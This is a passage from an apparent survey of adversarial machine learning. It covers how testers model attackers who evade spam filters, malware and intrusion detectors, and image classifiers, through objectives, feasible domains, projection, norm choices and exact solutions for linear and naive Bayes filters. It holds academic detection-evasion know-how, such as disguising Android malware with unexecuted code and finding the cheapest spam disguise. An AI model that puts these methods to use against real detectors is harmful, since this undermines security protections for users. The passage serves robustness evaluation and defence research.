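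Word features are harder, because a word is either present or absent and the spammer has to combine several changes. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a given word can affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A word with a tiny weight matters only if other words can bring the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination is as hard as choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

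The spammer can still get within a factor of two of the minimum if every change to his sales pitch counts equally. He starts from a message that the filter accepts and undoes any change that isn't needed for acceptance. He also replaces two changes with one whenever the filter still accepts the result. When neither step works any more, the message has fewer than twice the minimum number of changes. Otherwise, its two weakest changes would contribute so little that a strong change from the accepted message with the fewest changes could replace both.

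### Budget, least change, and profit

An attacker with a budget $B$ maximises the gain $g(x')$ subject to $d(x,x')\le B$, where $d$ measures the size of the change from $x$ to $x'$. A least-change attacker, such as Lowd and Meek's spammer, minimises $d(x,x')$ subject to the classifier being wrong. In the other common form, the attacker maximises benefits minus costs, with no fixed limit on either. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer is an example, with a cost for each added word.

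Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, use a benefit-minus-cost objective of this kind:

$$g(v;c)=R(v)-c_d\,\mathbf 1[c(v)=1].$$

The attack $v$ earns a reward $R(v)$, and the attacker loses $c_d$ if the classifier $c$ detects it. The attacker keeps the reward even after detection, because detection often comes late. A malicious app may earn money for weeks before the store removes it. With $c_d=4$, a detected attack worth 10 yields 6, which is more than an undetected attack worth 5 yields. The least-change form excludes the detected attack because it only allows attacks that the classifier gets wrong.

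If the attacker knows the classifier and evasion is worth a fixed amount $V$, maximising profit mostly reduces to minimising the change needed for evasion. The attacker finds the cheapest evasion and uses it if it costs less than $V$. When the attacker is uncertain about the classifier, a larger change may be worth its extra cost if it makes success more likely.

Researchers disagree about which form a security test should use. Biggio and Roli consider the smallest change a poor model of an attacker and favour maximum-confidence attacks within a budget. Repeating the attack at increasing budgets gives a security evaluation curve, which shows how far performance falls for any change up to a given size. They argue that minimally changed examples give guarantees only for an average size of change. They also point out that Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences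 proposed against minimally changed examples.

The argument for least change is that it measures sensitivity directly. Each input gets one number, its distance to the nearest error, and nobody has to choose a budget in advance. Biggio and Roli's objection about averages applies to a tester who reports only the mean distance. If three inputs have distances of 1, 2 and 9, the mean is 4, which hides the fact that two of them fail at a budget of 2. A tester who keeps all three distances can work out the success rate at every budget, and *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) plots success rate against budget in this way. Conversely, repeated budget attacks can find the least change. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) does this with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of budgets that could contain the smallest successful one.

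Against a known classifier, exact solutions of the two forms give the same information about whether an attack succeeds. The difference between the forms matters when the attacker has only a stand-in model, because a least-change attack stops at the stand-in's boundary, where a small difference in the real model can make it fail. Biggio and Roli's argument is therefore strongest for limited-knowledge tests.

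### The penalty weight

Optimisation software often handles a constraint by turning it into a penalty. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replace the least-change problem with

$$\min_{\delta}\ D(\delta)+c\,f(\delta),$$

where $D$ is the size of the change and $f(\delta)\le0$ exactly when the attack succeeds. The weight $c$ sets how much success counts relative to size. They state that, for some $c>0$, the solution matches that of the original problem.

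Every solution $\delta_c$ of the penalised problem is also a best attack for a budget equal to its own size, $D(\delta_c)$. If an attack of the same size or smaller had a lower $f$, it would also have a lower total, so $\delta_c$ would not be a solution. This holds for any functions $D$ and $f$.

Converting a budget to a weight is only safe if $D$ and $f$ are convex and some mild conditions hold. When changes are discrete, a budget may have no equivalent weight. Suppose one change lowers a spam score by 3 and uses 2 units of budget, and another lowers it by 1 and uses 1 unit. With a budget of 1, the spammer should make only the second change. If he instead minimises the units used plus $c$ times the score, the first change is worthwhile once $c$ exceeds $2/3$ and the second only once $c$ exceeds 1, so no weight selects the second change alone.

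Carlini and Wagner's statement about least change also depends on the choice of $f$. Suppose an attack succeeds once a single number $\delta$ reaches 1, and write $(a)^+$ for $a$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With $D=\delta$ and $f=(1-\delta)^+$, any weight $c$ above 1 gives the right answer, $\delta=1$. With $f=\big((1-\delta)^+\big)^2$, a large $c$ gives $\delta=1-1/(2c)$, which always falls slightly short, because the squared penalty is so flat near $\delta=1$ that the last bit of change would add more to $D$ than it would remove from $cf$.

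With neural networks, gradient methods may also stop at a poor solution, and the weight $c$ affects which one they reach. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. With $c$ above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary, because the early steps moved quickly towards success without keeping the change small. They therefore searched for the smallest weight that worked. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they found with any weight, and in 98% it was within 30%.

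A tester can tune $c$ freely in this procedure because it is only used to find small changes. In a benefit-minus-cost objective, the corresponding weight represents how much the attacker values success, so the tester has to estimate it.

### Replacing success with a smooth loss

Gradient methods don't work on an objective that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A tiny change to an image almost never changes its label, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Researchers therefore maximise a smooth loss, and the choice of loss can make the same classifier look much more or less robust.

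The most common choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is also the usual training loss for classification networks. It grows as the true label becomes less probable, but a higher loss does not always mean success. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) compares two altered versions of an image with ten possible labels. The network still classified the first correctly, although the true label's probability was only 30.25% (a loss of 1.196). It misclassified the second, in which the true label had a probability of 34.74% (a loss of 1.057). In the failed attack, the probability taken from the true label had spread over several wrong labels, none of which became more probable than the true one.

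With ten labels, a loss below $\log 2\approx0.69$ means the network is right, because the true label has more than half the probability. A loss above $\log10\approx2.30$ means it is wrong. In between, either is possible. With two labels the ambiguous range vanishes, and cross-entropy becomes

$$-\log p_y=\log(1+e^{m}),$$

where $m$ is the margin. This is a strictly increasing function of $m$, so the two objectives have the same best attack.

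They can still behave differently in a computer. The slope of this loss with respect to $m$ is $1-p_y$. If the true label leads by 20 points, the slope is about two billionths. With a large enough lead, rounding can make the slope exactly zero, and the attack stops.

Researchers studying machines that read paper ballots ran into this problem. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) avoided it by using a loss based on the difference between logits, whose slope does not vanish in this way. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a cross-entropy attack that could change every pixel to any value. The attacker could have replaced each image with one from another class, so accuracy should have fallen to zero. On one model it did not, even after extensive tuning. The failure clearly came from the attack, so the researchers switched to a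 logit-difference loss.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses in 2016, using 1,000 digit images and varying the penalty weight for each. For target labels of average difficulty, and with one way of keeping pixel values valid, cross-entropy and the margin between logits both always succeeded, with mean Euclidean changes of 4.35 and 3.47 respectively. The same margin calculated from probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Its mean change was 3.22, but that average leaves out the failures. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which is hard to reconcile with these success rates.

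In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the same 100-step gradient attack with different losses against networks that other researchers had trained to resist attack. The table gives the percentage of small colour images that each of four of these networks still classified correctly. Its last column comes from a public benchmark that combines several attacks and uses at least 4,900 steps.

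| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Combined attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 53.08 |
| YOPO | 87.20 | 46.05 | 47.02 | 44.83 |
| MMA training | 83.28 | 47.69 | 48.66 | 39.76 |

The cross-entropy attack made the first network look almost immune, while the margin attack halved its accuracy. The gap was much smaller on the other fourteen networks tested on these images at the same budget. The margin attack lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.7 points more than cross-entropy on eleven of them and did slightly worse on the other three. For MMA training, both single-loss attacks overstated accuracy by at least 7.9 points. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the problem with cross-entropy to rounding errors and propose rescaling the logits at each step to limit these errors.

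Rounding cannot be the only cause, because the choice of loss also matters to attacks that do not use gradients. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that improve the loss. With a limit of 15,000 steps, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin. The median number of steps was similar (335 and 366), so the loss made little difference on easy images. When the cross-entropy attack targeted a single wrong label from early on, its success rate rose to 98.0%. This suggests that plain cross-entropy wastes steps by raising the scores of several wrong labels at once.

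### Do real attackers optimise?

Real attackers may have very different objectives from these. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examines the scenarios that researchers use to justify studying small image changes. In the most popular one, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. That attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. In another of the paper's examples, a pirate streaming a boxing match wants to evade a copyright detector. His viewers will tolerate obvious cropping, so he has no reason to look for the smallest possible change.

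Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. They exempt some work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes games that limit the norm of the attacker's change as "primarily tools for basic research", valuable because they are clear and hard to win.

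Even attackers who want to evade a classifier may not compute anything. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of attackers who do. In slides about the work, Apruzzese reports that the team found no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. A security company then gave the team data from a working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. The team concludes that real attackers rely on simple tactics. In a 2023 Robust Intelligence talk, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, two of its members presented 11 tactics that phishers use.

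This evidence makes it unlikely that phishing attackers widely used gradients at that time, but it could miss some attacks. An incident report may not include how the attacker found a successful input. The uncertain samples also lay close to the detector's decision boundary. A maximum-confidence attack aims to get as far past the boundary as possible, so if it worked, the detector would confidently call the page legitimate and the page would not be among those samples.

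*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. It argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical, since outsiders cannot see these detectors' gradients or easily query the detectors. It relies on earlier research for these claims and adds no new incidents.

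An attacker can also optimise without gradients. A phisher who tries variants of a page and keeps the one that gets through is searching for a better value of $g$, though not very efficiently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection by modelling an attacker who picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. The procedure is otherwise the same as in the gradient attack.

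Defenders of the formulation have a more general reply, which is that an optimal attacker is a bound and need not resemble anyone. If the true target is $\theta_0$, every attack $A'$ in the feasible domain satisfies

$$g(A';\theta_0)\le\max_{A''\in\Omega(A)}g(A'';\theta_0).$$

This bound holds however the attacker chose $A'$, so a system that withstands the best attack also withstands attacks by lazy or irrational attackers. The bound requires perfect knowledge, because an attacker who maximises expected gain under uncertainty may do worse than one who makes a lucky guess.

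It also requires a correct feasible domain and an exact solution. A domain defined by a limit on pixel changes, for example, excludes knocking over a stop sign. An approximate attack gives only a lower limit on the best attacker's possible gain, as the 79% and 40% accuracies of the same network illustrate. Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking for impossible results, such as a defence that appears to resist a white-box attacker better than a black-box one. Such a result usually means the white-box attacker's search got stuck.

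A bound on the attacker's gain limits the defender's loss only if the two are linked. A filter that resists the best evasion attack may still fail against a merchant who wants it to block real orders. The tester can cover every motive by setting $g$ equal to the defender's loss, but Dritsoula and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. They argue that a defender who prepares for an attacker with exactly opposite interests will do worse against a real one, who mainly wants to profit. Biggio and Roli accept that real attackers may not have the objectives researchers assume, and suggest comparing the assumed objective with observed attacks and correcting it where they don't match.

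## What the attacker is able to change

Besides an objective, the tester has to choose a feasible domain $\Omega(A)$ that suits the data. A pixel can take almost any value regardless of its neighbours' values, but a careless change to a program may stop it from running.

### Limits on features and on points

The most common domain for a single input $x$ combines two limits. A norm ball contains every input within a distance $B$ of $x$, and a box keeps each feature between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$:

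$$\Omega(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le B\ \text{ and }\ l_i\le x'_i\le u_i\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

For an image, the box keeps each pixel value between 0 and 255.

A box can also fix a feature, by setting $l_i=u_i=x_i$. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network connection's round-trip time, which an intruder does not control. Setting only $l_i=x_i$ lets a feature rise but not fall. This suits malware, because deleting code may break the program, while adding instructions that never run leaves it working. Biggio and Roli mention adding such instructions to evade detectors that inspect code without running it. If each feature records whether a component is present, the attacker can only turn 0s into 1s. Against a linear classifier, only components with negative weights are then worth adding.

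In poisoning, the domain also limits the number of injected points. If a filter retrains on 10,000 existing messages plus the attacker's, and the attacker can supply up to 1% of the total, the limit is $m=101$ messages. With $n$ features per message, the attacker chooses $101n$ values at once. The tester must also decide whether the attacker controls the labels. The attack on SpamBayes used dictionary-filled messages that only needed to be labelled "spam", as they probably would be anyway.

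### How projection works

Many attacks improve the objective in small steps, and a step can land outside the domain. Projection replaces the resulting point $z$ with the nearest feasible one:

$$P_\Omega(z)=\arg\min_{x'\in\Omega}\|x'-z\|_2.$$

For a box, the squared distance is a sum with one term per feature, so the attacker can treat each feature separately. A value above its upper limit drops to that limit, a value below its lower limit rises to it, and the rest stay as they are. This operation is called clipping. For a Euclidean ball, the point moves straight back towards $x$ until it is within distance $B$:

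$$P(z)=x+\min\!\Big(1,\frac{B}{\|z-x\|_2}\Big)(z-x).$$

Applying one operation after the other gives a point in both the ball and the box, but often not the nearest one. Suppose $x=(0.9,0)$, both features must stay between 0 and 1, and the Euclidean budget is 0.5. A step of $(0.6,0.8)$ from $x$ gives $z=(1.5,0.8)$.

| Method | Change from $x$ | Length of change | Distance to $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
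| Shrink to the ball, then clip | (0.100, 0.400) | 0.412 | 0.640 |
| Clip, then shrink to the ball | (0.062, 0.496) | 0.500 | 0.618 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.490) | 0.500 | 0.588 |

Shrinking first wastes budget on the first feature, which the clipping then takes back. Clipping first makes the attacker give up some of the small change that the first feature still allows. The exact projection has the form

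$$x'=\operatorname{clip}\big(x+t(z-x)\big),$$

where $t$ is the largest number up to 1 that keeps $x'$ within the ball. This follows from adding a multiple of the ball constraint to the squared distance, which again leaves a separate problem for each feature. The clipped change never gets shorter as $t$ grows, so a binary search finds $t$ quickly.

When the limit is on the largest change to any feature, the ball is a box. Its intersection with another box is also a box, so clipping each feature once to its range in that intersection gives the exact projection.

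### Many slight changes or a few strong ones

Suppose a linear classifier has weights $(4,2,2,1)$ and the attacker has a budget of 1. The best attack depends on which norm measures the budget:

| Limit of 1 on | Best change | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change, $\|\delta\|_\infty$ | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 9 |
| Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2$ | (−0.8, −0.4, −0.4, −0.2) | 5 |
| Total change, $\|\delta\|_1$ | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |

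The first limit applies to each feature separately, so the attacker changes them all. Under a limit on total change, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest weight, as in Lowd and Meek's problem with equal costs. If that feature reaches the end of its allowed range, the attacker moves on to the one with the next largest weight. The Euclidean limit counts squares, so each further change to the same feature uses up more of the limit, and the attacker spreads the change across features in proportion to their weights.

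The same result follows from the shapes of the balls. A linear score on a ball with corners always has a minimum at one of them. Every feature changes by the full amount at a corner of the cube defined by $\|\delta\|_\infty$, but only one feature changes at a corner of the diamond defined by $\|\delta\|_1$.

Attacks on neural networks follow the same patterns, with the gradient in place of the weights. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) breaks well-known attacks into interchangeable parts, one of which converts the gradient into a step. When the limit is on the largest change to any one feature, the step uses only the sign of each gradient component. When the limit is on the Euclidean length of the change, the step is the gradient rescaled to length 1. When the limit is on the number of features changed, often written $\|\delta\|_0$, the step changes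 only the feature with the largest gradient component. If features are 0 or 1, as in a word-based spam filter, the number of features changed equals the total change.

### Features that depend on one another

Many features cannot vary independently. *TabularBench* (2024), a test suite for models that learn from tables, lets users write rules such as $F_0=F_1+F_2$. Suppose an attack step produces the record $(5,2,2)$, which breaks this rule. The nearest point that obeys it is about $(4.67,2.33,2.33)$, which can't be used if the features are counts, because counts must be whole numbers. Resetting $F_0$ to 4 moves the record further but satisfies the rule with whole numbers.

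*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes repairs of this kind. If a rule defines one feature by a formula, the attacker recalculates that feature from the others. The attacker rounds whole-number features towards their original values, because rounding in the direction of the change could push them past a limit. Other rules, such as $a\le b$, enter the objective as penalties, here $\max(0,a-b)$. The attacker still has to check the final record, because a penalty doesn't guarantee that the rule holds and a repair can move the record back outside the norm ball.

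Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules from data, using an algorithm that starts with a large set of candidate rules and deletes each one that a real record breaks. For example, if there are two yes-or-no features and every record has either two yeses or two noes, the surviving rules require the features to agree.

This method can treat a rare combination as impossible. Rules learned from training data alone rejected 1.7% of the network records and 0.45% of the web-page records in the test set, all of them genuine.

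### From feature vectors to real files

Even a vector that obeys all the known rules may not correspond to any real file. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains vectors, from the problem space, which contains objects such as programs and emails. A feature map $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its vector $\varphi(z)$.

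This map usually has no inverse. For example, the two "watch" messages that Barreno and colleagues imagined have the same vector. Some vectors correspond to no object. A vector that combines UDP with TCP flags describes traffic that cannot exist, because TCP and UDP are alternative protocols for sending data over the internet and only TCP uses those flags.

The attacker in the problem space looks for a transformation $T$ of the object itself:

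$$\max_{T\in\mathcal T}\ g\big(\varphi(T(z));\theta\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(z)\ \text{being valid}.$$

Pierazzi and colleagues define the problem by four constraints:

- Available transformations: the set $\mathcal T$ lists what the attacker can do to the object, such as adding code but not deleting any.
- Preserved meaning: the new object must still do its job. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so the attacker relies on a set of tests.
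- Plausibility: a person who inspects the object should find nothing odd. Automating this check is difficult, and researchers who disguised the authorship of source code surveyed developers instead.
- Resistance to preprocessing: the attack must survive steps such as image compression or the removal of unused code. The researchers who disguised source code avoided changing tabs and spaces, which are trivial to standardise.

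Changing the object in one way often changes other features too. A new function call may need parameters and supporting code, which can introduce components that the attacker did not choose. If $\delta^\star$ is the change that looked best in feature space, the new object has the vector

$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta^\star+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ contains these side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection, since the attacker starts from an ideal vector and ends up at one that a real object can have. Unlike clipping, however, it has no formula, and the attacker can seldom calculate $\eta$ exactly in advance. The side effects may move the score in either direction.

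A search in feature space is still useful because if a valid file evades the classifier, so does its vector. If an exact search covers the vectors of all valid files and finds no evading vector, then no valid file can evade the classifier. Finding an evading vector doesn't prove that an evading file exists, because there may be no valid file with that vector. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evading vector guarantees an evading file if valid transformations can produce every vector in the domain. Images come close to this condition, since an attacker can set each pixel independently.

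To show that such attacks are practical, the team collected about 170,000 Android apps and trained DREBIN, a linear malware detector whose features record whether an app contains components such as permissions and web addresses. They also trained a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attack added code from harmless apps to malicious ones but kept it from running. They applied it to the malicious test apps that each detector had caught, 5,330 for the original and 4,108 for the hardened version.

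Excluding apps on which the software hit an error, every modified app evaded detection, usually after less than 100 seconds of modification. The modified apps also had to install and start on an emulator, which the team describes as a basic check that could not cover every path through a program. The team argues that code from real apps is plausible by construction, but asking analysts to spot the modified apps would have been a harder test of plausibility.

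### How much the constraints protect

In two studies, Sheatsley and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about whether a classifier is safer when attackers have fewer valid moves. Both studies used NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network intrusion records.

In the 2020 study, Sheatsley and colleagues checked the protocol rules after every change. If the attack replaced a UDP service with a TCP one, for example, it also switched the protocol and set to zero all features that TCP does not allow. More than 95% of their attacks made malicious traffic look harmless. In one run, the attack changed about four features per record on average.

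They then made random sets of features unchangeable. The success rate began to fall markedly when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and it was still just under 50% with five. The team concluded that the constraints did not make the classifier robust. But the study produced feature vectors, not traffic, and nearly all the successful vectors changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol. An attack on a web server can hardly be sent as chat traffic, so some of these vectors probably don't correspond to any working attack. Making random sets of features unchangeable does not fully answer this objection, because the features an intruder cannot change are not a random selection.

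A year later, Sheatsley and colleagues applied learned rules to 11 features of the intrusion records and 10 features of web pages, some of them phishing pages. Up to 82% of the vectors from a standard projected gradient attack broke the rules. After the researchers tried to repair the vectors, the web page classifier recovered up to 34 points of accuracy. This time they concluded that constraints add robustness.

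The standard attack was badly suited to the task, which probably explains much of the disagreement. It changes many features slightly, so it breaks many rules at once. The repair could alter at most 20% of the features, and it failed for about 40% of the phishing vectors. The study counted every failed repair as a correct classification, so the recovered accuracy partly measures the weakness of the repair. An attack that changed one feature at a time broke the rules in at most 10% of cases after ten steps, and the repair worked nearly every time. Constraints clearly hinder attackers who ignore them, but a tester can learn little from these results about attackers who plan for the constraints.

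*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides stronger evidence on this point. It tested five kinds of neural network on four tabular datasets, whose rules covered fixed features, value limits, data types and relations between features. Every attack had the same Euclidean budget, and an invalid result counted as a failed attack. The table shows, for some of the networks, the percentage of attacked records they still classified correctly.

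| Data and network | No attack | Older gradient attack | Improved gradient attack | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, RLN | 94.4 | 92.8 | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

The older attack made almost every network look safe. The improved version adapts its step size, repairs the record at every step and also tries a random starting point. It broke several networks under the same rules, so those networks had looked robust only because the older attack searched poorly.

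The botnet data have 360 linear rules, far more than the phishing data (14) or the medical data (30). Neither gradient attack succeeded on the botnet data. Evolutionary search, which mutates candidate records and keeps the best, reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero. Allowing larger changes made little difference on these data, but longer searches did. RLN classified 94.0% of the attacked records correctly after the normal search and none after ten times as many rounds. Two networks, including STG, withstood the longest search. They may be robust, although a better search could defeat them.

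### The argument over norm balls

Critics object that small norm balls make attacks easy to compute but do not describe real attackers. The usual defence of a norm is that it measures what a person would notice, but nobody looks at a network record the way they look at an image. The record's features also have no common scale, so a Euclidean distance that adds a change in packet rate to a change of protocol has no clear meaning. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues argued that outside images, which features an attacker can change matters more than how far all of them can move, so they preferred to count the changed features.

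Even the number of features changed can be a misleading measure of the attacker's effort, because adding one piece of code can change many features with little extra effort. Attackers had to change more features to evade the hardened Android detector, on average more than 50, but the modified apps had much the same general statistics as those that evaded the ordinary detector. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by a norm overestimates how robust the hardened detector is.

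Changing features can also be expensive in ways that a norm does not measure. In their chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues argue that senders of image spam would have needed more colours and elements to match the visual features of legitimate pictures, which would have made the files larger and more expensive to send.

The main argument for norm balls is that they make tests comparable. Two laboratories that use the same data, norm and budget can rank defences without first agreeing on what a spammer can change. In 2022, Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged the dispute over norms but used them because most published attacks do, which allowed them to compare 576 attacks on seven datasets. The rankings depended heavily on the data, the budget and whether the model had been trained to resist attacks. A shared norm makes results comparable within one setting, but the best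 attack there may do poorly in another. A tester making a security claim about a particular system still has to justify the domain.

### Domains that are too small or too large

Enlarging the domain can never hurt an attacker who finds the best attack. If $\Omega_1$ is contained in $\Omega_2$, then

$$\max_{A'\in\Omega_1}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}[g(A';\theta)]\ \le\ \max_{A'\in\Omega_2}\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}[g(A';\theta)].$$

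A domain that is too small can make a system look safe when it is not. One earlier study of Android malware allowed at most 20 changed features, a limit that would probably have hidden most attacks on the hardened detector. A domain that is too large includes attacks that nobody can carry out, and the designer may give up accuracy on ordinary data to stop them.

The same domain can exclude attacks that would work and allow others that would not. To preserve the character of an attack, Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) kept each feature within the range seen in that class of attack. If recorded floods of traffic all have a normalised packet rate between 0.75 and 1, the simulated attacker may not go below 0.75, even though a real flood might still work at 0.7. The domain also allows combinations of values that are each within range but would not work together.

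A tester who is unsure of the true domain can solve the problem for two domains, an inner one containing only changes that have passed a check on real objects and an outer one containing every change that might be possible. If both solutions are exact, the attacker's true best expected gain lies between them. In the example with two candidate models, budgets of 1.1 and 1.3 both give a best success probability of 0.6, so a tester who knows that the true budget lies between them has the exact answer. Budgets of 0.9 and 1.5 give probabilities of 0 and 1, which don't narrow the answer at all, so the tester would have to find out more about what the attacker can do.

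## Solving the test-time problem

Once a tester has chosen an objective and a feasible domain for evasion, the remaining task is to compute the best attack. A formula gives the best attack on a linear score. For naive Bayes filters and small neural networks, exact algorithms can find the optimum, though they can be slow. For large networks, testers rely on approximate searches, which sometimes find attacks much weaker than the best one.

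### A formula for linear scores

Changing the input of a linear classifier by $\delta$ changes its score by $w\cdot\delta$. The attacker wants the change of size at most $B$ that lowers the score the most. The answer depends on the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest value that $w\cdot u$ can take when $u$ has norm at most 1:

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}w\cdot u.$$

Every allowed change has the form $\delta=-Bu$ for some such $u$, and it lowers the score by $B\,w\cdot u$. The largest possible reduction is therefore

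$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le B}(-w\cdot\delta)=B\,\|w\|_*.$$

The dual of the largest-change norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the dual of the total-change norm is the largest absolute weight. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. For the weights $(4,2,2,1)$ these dual norms are 9, 4 and 5, which match the reductions found earlier for a budget of 1. The formula also gives the smallest budget needed to evade. If the score exceeds the threshold by $G$, a budget of $G/\|w\|_*$ brings it down to the threshold.

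If the attacker does not know the weights, the expected reduction again depends only on the mean weight vector $\bar w$, so the best the attacker can achieve is $B\|\bar w\|_*$. An attacker who learned the weights first would achieve $B\,\mathbb E\|w\|_*$ on average. The difference,

$$B\big(\mathbb E\|w\|_*-\|\bar w\|_*\big),$$

is the value of perfect information for an attacker who wants the lowest expected score.

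This difference is never negative because, by the triangle inequality, the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. Averaging the weights cancels the parts that differ between models. If $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, the mean is zero and no change lowers the expected score, although an attacker who knew the sign could lower it by $B\|w\|_*$.

How much the attacker loses depends on the norm. The table uses the earlier pair of models, with weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

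| Limit on | Dual norm of the mean weights | Mean of the dual norms | Loss per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Euclidean length | 0.72 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Total change | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |

Under a limit on the largest change, the attacker can lower both features by the full amount, so knowing the model would not help. If the limit is on total change, the attacker has to guess which feature to lower. More generally, uncertainty about the model does not reduce the attacker's expected gain under a limit on the largest change, as long as the possible models agree on the sign of every weight. Under the Euclidean limit, the same is true only if their weight vectors all point in the same direction.

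### The cheapest disguise for a spam message

A word is either in a message or not, so a spammer cannot spread small changes over many words. Dalvi and colleagues treat this case exactly. Their spammer maximises the expected utility

$$\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\big[u(c(x'),y)-W(x,x')\big],$$

where $x'$ is the altered version of message $x$, $c(x')$ is the label that the filter gives it, $u$ is what that label is worth to the spammer when the true label is $y$, and $W$ is the cost of the alteration. The spammer knows the filter and alters only spam, so each spam message is a separate problem, which comes down to finding its cheapest successful disguise.

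The score of a naive Bayes filter is a sum with one term per feature. Changing feature $i$ to the value $v$ therefore lowers the score by a fixed gain $\Delta_{iv}$, whatever else the spammer changes, and costs $W_{iv}$. If the score exceeds the threshold by $G$, the cheapest disguise solves an integer program in which $d_{iv}$ is 1 for each change the spammer makes and 0 otherwise:

$$\min\sum_{i,v}W_{iv}d_{iv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i,v}\Delta_{iv}d_{iv}\ge G,\quad\sum_v d_{iv}\le1\ \text{for every } i.$$

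The filter's penalties affect $G$. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter blocks a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. With the harshest penalty, the odds must exceed 500.5 to 1, which leaves the spammer a smaller gap to close.

The program is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Here the items packed are the changes the spammer leaves out, their value is the cost he avoids, their weight is the gain he gives up, and the limit is the gain he can spare. Dalvi and colleagues note that the knapsack problem reduces to theirs, so theirs is NP-hard.

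Suppose the gap is 5 and the spammer has four possible changes, each to a different feature:

| Change | Gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Making all four changes gains 10, which is 5 more than the spammer needs. Leaving out C and D gives up exactly 5 and reduces the cost from 7.5 to 3. The lowest-cost disguise is therefore A and B, and the spammer should attack only if success is worth more than 3. A spammer who picks changes by gain per unit of cost takes B and D first and then still needs A, for a total cost of 3.5. A tester who relied on this shortcut would wrongly conclude that a spammer who values success at 3.2 has no profitable attack.

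Dalvi and colleagues solve the program by dynamic programming, which builds the answer from smaller problems. They round the gains to whole units and let $M(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least $w$ units using only the first $i$ features. The spammer either leaves feature $i$ alone or changes it to some value $v$:

$$M(i,w)=\min\Big\{M(i-1,w),\ \min_v\big[W_{iv}+M(i-1,w-\Delta_{iv})\big]\Big\}.$$

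The cost is 0 if $w\le0$, and infinite if $w>0$ but no features remain. In the example, the algorithm fills in this table row by row:

| Changes considered | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | $w=3$ | $w=4$ | $w=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
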